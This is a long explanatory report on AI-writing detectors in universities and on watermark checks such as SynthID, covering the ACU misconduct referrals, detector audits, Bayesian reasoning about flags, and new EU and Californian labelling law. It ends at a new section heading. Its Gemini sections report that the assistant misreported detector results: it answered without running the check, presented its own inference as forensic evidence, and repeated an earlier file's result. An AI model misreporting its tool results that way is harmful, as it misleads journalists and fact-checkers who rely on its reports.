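Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 referrals for suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents. Bergin reported the figures in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (2025) for the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated" but gave no total of her own. She said ACU had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed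 breaches involved AI.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 did not. If ACU dismissed a quarter of the referrals and confirmed the rest, it confirmed about 4,500, and half of those, about 2,250, had nothing to do with AI. Either the documents overstate the share of AI cases, many referrals ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach, or the two sides counted different things. The dismissal figure covers every kind of misconduct, so it is not the detector's error rate. ACU has not disclosed how many students it wrongly accused.

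Turnitin, which universities had long used to find copied passages, added the detector in 2023. The detector highlights the text it attributes to AI and reports what percentage of the essay that text makes up. One paramedic student's report gave a figure of 84%, which is a share of the text and not the probability that he cheated. ACU's staff guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, described the score as an initial flag that should never be the sole evidence, and suggested looking for other signs, such as invented references. Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin alone. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on nothing but the report. When the paramedic student asked for further evidence, ACU sent him a copy of his own essay, identical to the report but without the highlighting.

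Students told the ABC they had to prove their innocence, and integrity officers asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories. ACU says it has ended this practice. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this kept her from getting a graduate job. ACU (2025) switched the AI indicator off from 17 March 2025, describing the change as a pilot. According to Bergin, the university had known about problems with the tool for more than a year. Curtin University (2025), also in Australia, announced it would disable the same feature from 2026.

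### A question ChatGPT could not answer

In May 2023, Jared Mumm, who taught agriculture at Texas A&M University–Commerce, pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them, rather than using a detector, Inside Higher Ed reported. He then told the class that everyone would receive an "incomplete" and those he found guilty would get a zero. News reports suggested that the university had withheld diplomas. The university replied that nobody had failed the class or missed graduating as a result, though some students had temporary incomplete grades while Mumm looked into their work. Mumm later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

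ChatGPT had no way to know whether it had written a student's essay. A language model produces likely continuations of a conversation. It had no record of what it had written for other users, and nobody had trained it on essays of known origin to tell human writing from AI writing. When asked whether it wrote a tidy paragraph about animal science, it could only produce a plausible reply, and "yes" is plausible whoever the author was. Mumm could have found this out by pasting in something he had written himself.

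Turnitin's detector has at least been tested. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* reports that the detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers that students submitted before 2019, when AI could hardly have written them. A university can't judge from that figure alone how far to believe a flag.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through a hypothetical detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones.

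| | AI wrote 100 essays | AI wrote 10 essays |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Honest essays flagged | 9 | 9.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 49% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second a flag is right only about half the time, because honest essays are so common that a 1% error rate produces as many flags as the cheating does. The number of honest students flagged is nearly the same in both columns. When cheating is more common, each flag is more likely to be correct, but an honest student is no less likely to be flagged.

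Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. For a flag from this detector, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95, so a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 95. If AI wrote one essay in ten, those odds rise from 1:9 to 95:9, a probability of 91%. If AI wrote one in a hundred, they rise from 1:99 to 95:99, a probability of 49%. If ChatGPT says "yes" to human and AI-written essays equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, so Mumm should have been as suspicious after asking as before.

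A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose the flagged essay cites a book that does not exist, and that 20% of AI-written essays and 1% of honest ones cite invented books. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds of 95 to 99 become 1,900 to 99, or a probability of about 95% that the essay is AI-written. This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, so that a falsely flagged honest essay is no more likely than other honest essays to cite an invented book.

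A second detector will often fail that condition, because detectors trained on similar material tend to wrongly flag the same plain, formulaic prose. Suppose the second detector also flags half of the honest essays that the first one wrongly flagged, and catches 95% of the AI-written ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.9 instead of 95, and a second flag raises the probability that an essay is AI-written from 49% to only 65%.

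Evidence can also help the student. If 80% of honest writers could show a file history in which the essay grows over several days, and only 5% of those who used AI could, then producing one divides the odds that the essay was AI-written by 16. For a flagged essay with a 91% chance of being AI-written, that lowers the chance to 40%. Failing to produce a history raises the odds less than fivefold, because a fifth of honest students would have none to show. ACU's requests for notes were therefore a reasonable way to clear students, but missing notes were weaker evidence that a student had used AI.

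Universities rarely know their base rate of AI-written work. Turnitin's detector flagged some AI writing in 53.6% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026, and rated 10% of submissions as more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). These figures include the detector's mistakes, so they cannot be used to check its accuracy. The relevant base rate also depends on how essays are chosen for testing. A lecturer who tests only work that looks odd probably starts from a higher base rate than a university that screens everything.

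Detectors also check each student's work repeatedly. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are random, a student who writes 32 honest essays during a degree has about a 28% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. If the errors are instead concentrated on particular writing styles, fewer students are affected, but those students may be flagged repeatedly. A disciplinary panel could easily mistake the second flag for corroboration.

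### What the audits found

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago audit, tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open-source one based on the language model RoBERTa. It used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. Four AI models then wrote matching passages. The audit included no student essays and did not test Turnitin.

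With the cut-off at the midpoint of each tool's scale, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. The open-source detector flagged 95% of them. Pangram missed 1–3% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them, and GPTZero missed 0.3–3%. Originality.ai missed 3% of those by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. Programs that reword AI text to disguise it made some detectors miss far more.

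Short passages were harder to classify. On human restaurant reviews of under 50 words, the false positive rate reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, and Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short texts. GPTZero missed up to a fifth of the short AI-written restaurant reviews. Turnitin recommends a minimum of 300 words, which rules out many short answers and discussion posts.

Jabarian and Imas propose that institutions begin with a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will accept. A tester then sets each detector's cut-off to keep false positives on human text within the cap, and compares how much AI text each detector misses. Under a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of the AI passages and Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%. GPTZero missed all of them because its scores bunch together so tightly that no cut-off gave a false positive rate between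 zero and 0.7%, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. Under a cap of 1%, it missed at most 3%.

The proposal requires the institution to decide openly how many false accusations it will tolerate, instead of leaving that decision to a vendor's default setting. But the cap's reliability depends on the sample used to set it. Jabarian and Imas set the cut-offs and measured the errors on the same passages, which makes every tool look somewhat more accurate than it is. Zero errors in 1,992 passages is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.15%, or 150 false flags for every 100,000 honest essays, even if the essays resemble the passages.

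In tests from 2026, AI-writing detectors rarely flagged human text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors on 495 passages from before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. All three caught nearly all AI text written from a simple instruction, but missed 10–18% when the model had five samples of an author's work to imitate. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran Pangram on 5,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one.

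The closest thing to a test on student work is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran detectors on nearly 7,500 applications, each with at least five essays, submitted to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. In the three years before ChatGPT could have affected the essays, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. These rates hold only for the strictest setting. Both tools can also return a "mixed" verdict, and treating those essays as AI-written raised the false positives considerably.

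| Human text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages, six genres | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | Jabarian and Imas |
| 495 passages by well-known authors | 0% | 0% | 3.8% | Epoch AI |
| 5,000 scientific abstracts | 0.02% | – | – | Nakajima and Mizuno |
| Applicants with any essay flagged | 0.3% | 0.8% | – | Isley and colleagues |

By 2025 GPTZero was flagging at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme forbade AI. If its false positive rate had not changed, at most about one in 70 of those applicants was flagged by mistake. When AI use is this common, a good detector's flag on this kind of essay is strong evidence of AI use. None of these studies tested the tool that ACU used.

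### Human writing that AI has edited

All these tests compare purely human text with text that a model wrote or rewrote in full. Many students do something in between, such as drafting an essay themselves and asking a chatbot to tidy the English. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap on false positives would keep detectors from flagging such light editing, but they did not test this.

Other studies give reason to doubt the detectors. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had a small language model make extremely minor edits to human writing. Pangram classified 43% of the edited samples as AI text, and GPTZero classified 65% that way. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) applied light editing to scientific abstracts from 2013–2015, which were certainly written by humans. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38%.

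Whether those flags are errors depends on the university's rules. ACU banned generative AI and unauthorised paraphrasing and translation tools, so a student there who had a chatbot rephrase a draft broke the rules. A university that allows help with grammar would be accusing a student who had followed its rules. GPTZero's "AI written" category explicitly includes human text that AI has rewritten, so a flag can be correct about the wording and still lead to a false accusation that the student didn't do the thinking.

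### Non-native writers

The best-known criticism of text detectors is that they penalise people writing in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays AI-written, compared with 5.1% of the American students' essays. About a fifth of the Chinese students' essays received that label from all seven detectors.

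The suspected cause was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. The model reads word by word and assigns each word a probability given the words before it. Averaging the surprise over N words gives the entropy:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(word | preceding words)

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Models tend to write predictable sentences, so some detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. Language learners with a small vocabulary also write predictable sentences, so these detectors could wrongly flag their work. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes an experiment that supports this explanation. False flags fell sharply when ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of Chinese students' essays, and rose when it simplified American students' essays.

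According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded that its tool showed a significant gap only in texts below its 300-word minimum, but this is the company's account of its own product. In an independent study, *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and found the pattern reversed. Learners' essays had an average entropy of 3.48, against 3.19 for native schoolchildren. Czech grammar is intricate, and the learners' mistakes raised entropy more than their limited vocabulary lowered it. Three types of detector showed no systematic bias against the learners, and current detectors worked well without relying on perplexity.

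Isley and colleagues studied English essays written before ChatGPT by applicants to a competitive master's programme. Neither international applicants nor those who had taken an English test attracted extra false positives. The 61.3% figure therefore should not be quoted as describing today's leading commercial tools. But these applicants write better English than many first-year undergraduates and have good reason to polish their essays. A smaller gap may persist among weaker writers, in short texts or in the free detectors a lecturer might try. Some people suspect that autistic writers' style triggers detectors, but the evidence is still anecdotal.

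### Trusting a tool that nobody can explain

Even if an audit covers the right kind of essay and finds very few errors, an accused student may still object that nobody can say why the detector flagged her work. Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* made this complaint when the university declined the product. A plagiarism report links each suspicious passage to its apparent source so that the student and lecturer can compare the two, but an AI score provides no such link. The detectors' makers don't have a full explanation either. In Gizmodo's *How Much Should You Trust AI Detection Tools?*, Pangram's chief executive describes a system that adds up hundreds of weak signals, and Originality.ai's chief executive calls his tool "a little bit of a black box".

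The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the usual terms in 2009, writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them. A commercial detector is opaque to a student in both ways. The company keeps the details secret, though it could disclose them. But even with full access, nobody could follow how the detector's many millions of adjustable numbers combine into one verdict.

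Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that belief in a simulation's results can be justified even if the simulation is essentially opaque. Their computational reliabilism extends Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations. Researchers may trust a simulation they cannot follow if they have good reason to think it usually gives correct results. That reason can come from four sources: checking the program and comparing its output with known cases, testing whether its results hold under small changes, its history of success and failure, and the judgement of experts who build and use it.

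Some of these grounds support trusting a text detector more than others. The audits compare its output with known cases, and it has years of correct verdicts on pre-ChatGPT essays. But its robustness is poor, since a few edits can get a human text flagged. This weakness is serious for a student who used a chatbot to fix her commas, though it matters little when estimating how common AI writing is. Relying on a record without an explanation has a precedent in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

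In 2022, Eamon Duede raised an objection about what kind of grounds these are. Scientists trust an instrument largely because somebody understands how it works. Physics explains why mercury rises with temperature, and why a mercury thermometer is useless below about −39 °C, where the metal freezes. Scientists trust an expert partly because the expert can give reasons and answer objections, and because colleagues can judge whether the reasons are good. A deep-learning system resembles both an instrument and an expert, but neither set of grounds applies to it. No theory connects the features of an essay to its score, and the system cannot defend its verdict. Duede leaves open whether relying on such systems is justified, but argues that the justification must be of a new kind, which philosophers have yet to work out.

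People can use theory to predict where a thermometer will fail before they take it outdoors, but they discover an AI-writing detector's limits by testing it or by accident. One of the Czech detectors was 99% accurate on texts like its training data, but it flagged as AI-written 80% of thesis abstracts that students had written before ChatGPT existed. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh text, and one of them flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages. An audit can therefore justify trust in a tool that nobody can explain, but without a theory there is little reason to extend that trust beyond the kind of text audited.

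An audit also helps an accused student less than a plagiarism report would, because it measures a detector's error rate across many essays and can't show that the detector was wrong about hers. She and any lecturer who wants to be fair to her therefore need other evidence, such as drafts or a conversation about the essay's argument.

### When the models change

Detectors and the AI models whose writing they try to detect both change from year to year. To measure the effect of these changes, Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They then trained their own detectors, each set to flag about 1% of human-written abstracts.

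A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. When the researchers trained it only on the same company's earlier models, as a detector's makers must when a new model appears, it still caught at least 85% of rewrites from 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. It caught only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The decline was abrupt, so the time since a detector's last test is a poor guide to whether it still works.

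Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of models used each word. The more two models differed, the worse a detector trained on one performed on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their predecessors. This finding is not a theory like the one that explains a thermometer, but it could give early warning that a detector will fail on a new model, because anyone can collect a sample of the model's writing and count the words.

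The change of models affected Pangram's misses far more than its false accusations. The version that flagged one human abstract in 5,000 missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Even with Muse-Glimmer, and with the false positive rate at the top of its margin of error, a flag multiplies the odds of AI use by more than 180. A clean result is almost no evidence that a human wrote the abstract. If one abstract in ten is Muse-Glimmer's work, an abstract that Pangram passes as human still has about an 8% chance of being Muse-Glimmer's.

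Honest writers are at greater risk when detectors are updated to keep up with new AI models. Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their specialised detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly everything, including almost all of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, because each detector added its own mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Every update involves some trade-off between catching AI text and wrongly flagging human writing, and the university may not know which balance the company chose.

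On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that both Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, and it has since released Pangram 4. A university could cheaply check the new version on archived essays that its students wrote in its own subjects before November 2022. That would measure the false positive rate on the right kind of text, but honest students may write differently now that they read so much AI prose, and old essays would not reflect that change. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, detectors flagged 9–15% of recent original abstracts, but nobody knows how many of those authors had used AI.

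## A watermark check reported by a chatbot

Deepware and Turnitin's detector both look for traces that AI leaves by accident, and those traces change as the models change. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI tool puts into its output on purpose so that a matching detector can find it. Google calls its version SynthID. In November 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that anyone could check an image for SynthID by asking Gemini.

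Two months later, on 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights activist in Minnesota, over a protest at a church. Kristi Noem, the US homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of an agent leading her away, in which she looked composed. About half an hour later, the White House posted an image of the same scene on X in which Levy Armstrong was crying.

The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes how its reporters uploaded the White House's file to Gemini, along with a cropped and re-encoded copy and Noem's version, and asked about SynthID. Gemini answered that Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two images, and The Intercept published a story saying so. A Google spokesperson then told the reporters that the company could not reproduce the result, and asked whether they could. On the second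 attempt, Gemini did not mention SynthID, though the reporters had asked about it by name. It called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, though they had asked about the version in which she was crying. Less than an hour later, on a third attempt, Gemini invoked SynthID and said the image was not made with Google AI.

Someone had certainly altered the picture, whatever Gemini answered. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* gives the other evidence. Levy Armstrong's defence lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she had not cried. Noem's version showed the same moment without tears, and Noem, who was on the other side, had no obvious reason to make Levy Armstrong look calmer than she was. Image searches found that Noem's version appeared online first, and found no copy of the crying version earlier than the White House's post. The White House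 referred reporters to a spokesperson's post that included the words "The memes will continue", and did not dispute the alteration.

The claim that Google's AI had made the change rested on Gemini alone and remains unsettled. SynthID may have missed a real watermark on the third attempt or wrongly found one on the first. Or Gemini may have misreported one of SynthID's results. A trained detector normally gives the same file the same score every time, so a reversal within a day looks more like a reporting error than a detection error, although Google may have changed something in between. The reporters had not kept the exact wording of their first question. They gave Google the files and asked it to check its logs, but it never explained the discrepancy.

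The Intercept trusted the tool too much, but not blindly. Its reporters repeated the test, published the contradictory answers, and changed the first story's headline two days after it ran.

### Hidden marks and signed records

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built the system, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. The system uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a finished image and returns a copy with slightly different pixel values. The decoder takes any image and produces a score that should be high if the image has the watermark.

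The developers train the two networks together. They mark an image, damage it with a random edit τ, such as a crop, a colour filter or JPEG compression, and see whether the decoder still finds the mark. They also damage the unmarked original in the same way and see whether the decoder correctly finds nothing. In simplified form, training looks for the encoder and decoder that minimise

average of [ loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked) ], while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

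The loss is a penalty for a wrong verdict, d measures how different two images look to a person, and ε is the largest difference the developers will accept. Raising ε makes the watermark easier to detect after heavy editing, but people may start to see it.

After training, the developers choose the score above which the decoder reports a mark. Gowal and colleagues tested a variant that Google supplies to partners, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. They set the cut-off so that the decoder would wrongly report a mark in about one of every 1,000 unmarked images. It found 99.98% of the marks after edits of random strength and 98% after the harshest combinations. Google ran these tests itself, and not on the exact version behind Gemini. Still, compression and cropping, which defeat many ordinary detectors, do little damage to the mark, because the developers chose the signal and trained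 the encoder to make it last.

The decoder can also return no verdict when a file's score would be ordinary for both marked and unmarked pictures. To judge this, the developers compare the score with those of pictures they know to be marked and pictures they know to be unmarked. If just one of 1,999 unmarked pictures scored as high, the chance of such a score without a mark is about (1 + 1) ÷ (1,999 + 1), or 0.1%. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, two common reasons for an unclear result are that the picture has too little detail to hold a mark and that the edit was very small. Changing one face in a news photograph might count as a small edit, but Gemini did not report an unclear result in any of its three answers about Levy Armstrong.

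Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than ordinary editing. Someone can run a marked picture through another image generator, which redraws it and may remove the mark. An attacker can also try to forge the mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

Content Credentials are a record, attached to a file, of which tool or camera made it and how people have edited it since. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the standard. The issuer signs the record with a secret key, so software can check who signed it and whether anyone has tampered with the file or its history. The record holds far more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose, since a screenshot or a file conversion can remove it.

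Camera makers and news organisations sign genuine pictures in the same way. Credentials can therefore help show that a photograph is genuine by linking it to someone who would take responsibility for it, whereas SynthID can only show that AI was involved. Neither could have shown whether Phyo Min Thein's confession was true.

### Why a missing mark proves so little

Suppose a watermark detector has a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. (These numbers are invented, though close to Google's results.) If it finds a mark, the odds that the company's tool processed the file are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, 0.98 ÷ 0.001 = 980. This evidence is about ten times as strong as a flag from the hypothetical essay detector, which is why fact-checkers value such results. In one case that The Intercept mentions, a SynthID check showed that a picture of federal agents flanking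 the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro was AI-made.

If the detector finds nothing, the file probably doesn't carry that company's mark. But most people who check a picture want to know whether any AI made it. Suppose the company's tools produce a fifth of AI-made pictures and nobody else's pictures carry its mark. The detector will then find nothing in about 80% of AI-made pictures and 99.9% of genuine ones. Someone who thought a picture equally likely to be AI-made or genuine should lower the probability of AI from 50% to only about 45%, whereas finding a mark would have raised it above 99%.

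Google overstates what a missing watermark shows. It tells users that if Gemini detects no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image, though the same help page says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. Gemini's third answer about Levy Armstrong repeated the overstatement. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, more carefully treats "not detected" as an absence of evidence. It lists several reasons OpenAI's own images can fail the check, including stripped metadata, a degraded watermark and an older model that never added one.

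### The detector and the assistant that reports its result

When a check works as intended, Gemini sends the file to SynthID and puts the result into words. It may instead answer without calling the detector, as seems to have happened on The Intercept's second attempt. It can also add details the detector could not have found. Gemini's first answer stated that technical markers indicated the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance". A watermark shows that a tool processed the picture, and Google's *SynthID Detector*, a separate checking portal, can highlight the parts that probably carry the watermark, but neither shows what the tool changed. Gemini presumably inferred the change by comparing the crying picture with Noem's, and presented the inference as part of the forensic result.

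In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories found another way a chatbot's report of a watermark check can be wrong. The site's staff noticed that Gemini gave contradictory results for the same video in different chats, Schenk reports in *Warning*. To find the cause, Schenk made a picture of a robot with Gemini, used a phone to photograph a colleague, and made a short video of each. In each of four chats, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a second file and asked again.

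| Chat | First file | Second file | Gemini's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real photograph | AI image | No watermark (wrong) |
| 2 | AI image | Real photograph | Watermark (wrong) |
| 3 | AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| 4 | Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

Gemini repeated the first file's result every time. Several of Schenk's colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, and it also occurred when the first file was an image and the second a video. Before each answer, Gemini briefly showed a message that it was connecting to a verification tool, so users had good reason to think it had checked the new file. Someone who tried the tool on one file per chat would have found nothing wrong. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Schenk's own tests appeared to confirm this.

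The fault could make Gemini give conflicting answers about the same file, depending on what the user had uploaded earlier in the chat. But nobody has shown that the fault existed in January, and it would not explain an answer that didn't mention SynthID.

Even rare reporting errors can remove most of the evidence a good detector provides. Suppose the assistant reports the invented detector's actual result 90% of the time and otherwise answers yes or no at random.

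- If the file has a mark, the chance of a "yes" is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932.
- If it has none, the chance of a "yes" is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509.

The likelihood ratio falls from 980 for the detector to about 18 for the assistant's report. For a picture with a 10% prior chance of carrying the mark, a "yes" from the detector raises the chance to 99%, but a "yes" from the assistant raises it to only 67%. Improving the detector would hardly help, because even a perfect one would give a ratio of only 19 when reported in this way. With the existing detector, an assistant that passed on the result 99% of the time would raise the ratio to about 163.

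If the assistant's errors are random, asking again in a fresh chat recovers much of the loss. Two "yes" answers from separate chats have a ratio of about 260. Asking more times can raise the ratio to nearly 980 but not above it, because every chat uses the same detector and repeats its mistakes. Asking again doesn't help if the assistant's errors are systematic. In Schenk's tests, a user who repeated the question about the second file in the same chat would presumably have received the same wrong answer.

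Unlike the false heatmaps from Tehran, a SynthID result can meet Hardwig's requirement that someone at the end of the chain has done the inquiry, because engineers have run the decoder on thousands of images and counted its errors. But readers of The Intercept's first story relied on the reporters, who relied on Gemini to report what SynthID had found. Trust in such a chain is warranted only if each source passes the result on faithfully and there is some reason to think so. Gowal and colleagues tested the decoder, not Gemini's reports of its results, so their tests could not justify trusting Gemini's answer.

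Companies can avoid the problem by reporting results without an assistant. OpenAI's public checker is a web page rather than a chat, and its interface for developers returns a separate result for each signal. In one sample response from OpenAI's guide, the software finds valid Content Credentials but no SynthID mark, and it reports both findings without combining them into a verdict. People who have to use Gemini can run Schenk's test in a few minutes with one picture they generated there and one photo they took.

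### A watermark on a picture of a real event

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, a sharp photograph spread online that showed a US pilot kneeling before a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have four fingers on each hand. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, in a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, found a SynthID watermark in the image. These signs suggested that AI had invented the scene.

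The scene appears to have been real. A video of it had been circulating since 2 March, satellite images confirmed the location, and reports from that day described Kuwait mistakenly shooting down three US aircraft. AFP also found an earlier, blurred copy of the photograph on Telegram that was otherwise identical to the sharp one. Somebody had probably used Google's AI to sharpen the blurred picture, which added details of the face and hands that were not in the original. The watermark correctly showed that Google's AI had processed the file, but it could not show whether the pilot had been there.

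How much AI enhancement matters depends on what it changes. AFP found the same mark in a picture of a huge fire near Erbil airport in Iraq. The fire was real, but it was far smaller in the original. In January, someone enhanced a grainy frame from a genuine video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Some viewers of the enhanced version mistook the phone in Pretti's hand for a weapon. The pilot's missing fingers do not change a viewer's understanding of what happened in Kuwait, but a phone that looks like a gun could change their opinion of a shooting. A watermark detector might give the same result in both cases, and only the original picture would show the difference.

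Enhancement also makes it easy to discredit a genuine photograph. Forging a SynthID mark takes technical skill, but anyone can upload a real picture to Google's AI, ask for a slight improvement and circulate the edited version. If the edit was large enough to carry a mark, the detector would correctly report it. Other people could then cite that report as proof that the event never happened, unless someone produced the original.

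### Public checkers and legal duties in December 2026

Google's and OpenAI's checkers now share some technology but recognise different content. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company's images would carry SynthID marks as well as Content Credentials, and audio followed in July. Google also said in May that it was bringing its checks to Search and Chrome (Quartz, 2026).

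| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where people can use it | Gemini, Google Search, Chrome | A public web page |
| Files | Images, video, audio | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Watermarks recognised | Google's own | OpenAI's own |
| Also reads Content Credentials | Yes, in Gemini on the web and Android | Yes, for OpenAI's own content |

Gemini does not detect the SynthID marks in OpenAI's pictures, and OpenAI's page does not detect those in Google's, so anyone who wants to rule out both companies' marks has to use both tools. Google limits each Gemini user to about ten image checks a day. In July, it was still restricting its separate portal to journalists and other media professionals, who had to join a waiting list.

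The European Union and California now require marks and a way to detect them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark the audio, images, video and text it produces in a form that software can read. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines that a mark without a means of detecting it does not comply, and that checkers should give results that people can read.

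The duty does not cover standard editing. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include minor cropping, noise reduction and sharpening for clarity, but substantial changes to a face need a mark. A new picture altered as Levy Armstrong's was would therefore seem to need one. The pilot's photograph is harder to classify, because the tool sharpened it by inventing parts of a face.

Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes have a separate duty to label them visibly. The hidden mark is not enough, because people should not need a tool to learn that they are looking at a deepfake. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that this duty does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake in a private capacity and posts it on social media. Works that are obviously satirical or artistic need only a disclosure that does not spoil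 them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content their systems generate, offer users a visible one, and supply a free tool that detects that content. Further duties for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

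The new arrangements are weakest for text. To comply with the AI Act, OpenAI now watermarks what ChatGPT writes for users in the EU by slightly shifting its random choices between words. At a 1% false positive rate, its detector found the mark in 69% of Spanish samples but only 42% of Romanian ones, though OpenAI has since strengthened the signal for some languages. Heavy paraphrasing or translation can remove the mark. OpenAI lets only approved research, academic and similar institutions use the detector. It considers this consistent with the Act, but the Commission's guidelines call for means of detection to be available to the people who may see the content.

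If the laws work, a missing mark will become more informative. Suppose four fifths of AI-made pictures carried marks, instead of the one fifth in the earlier example, and a single checker could read them all as reliably as before. Finding no mark would then lower the probability that a picture is AI-made from 50% to about 18%, compared with 45% in the earlier example. The Commission's guidelines require companies to make their detection systems work together, but Google's and OpenAI's checkers do not yet do so. People who intend to deceive can still choose a tool that adds no mark, so marks will probably be rarest among the fakes that do the most harm.

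## Chatbots and the photograph of the Minab cemetery

When a picture carries no watermark, people can still ask an AI assistant whether it is real. In March 2026, many people asked about a photograph of graves at the Minab cemetery.

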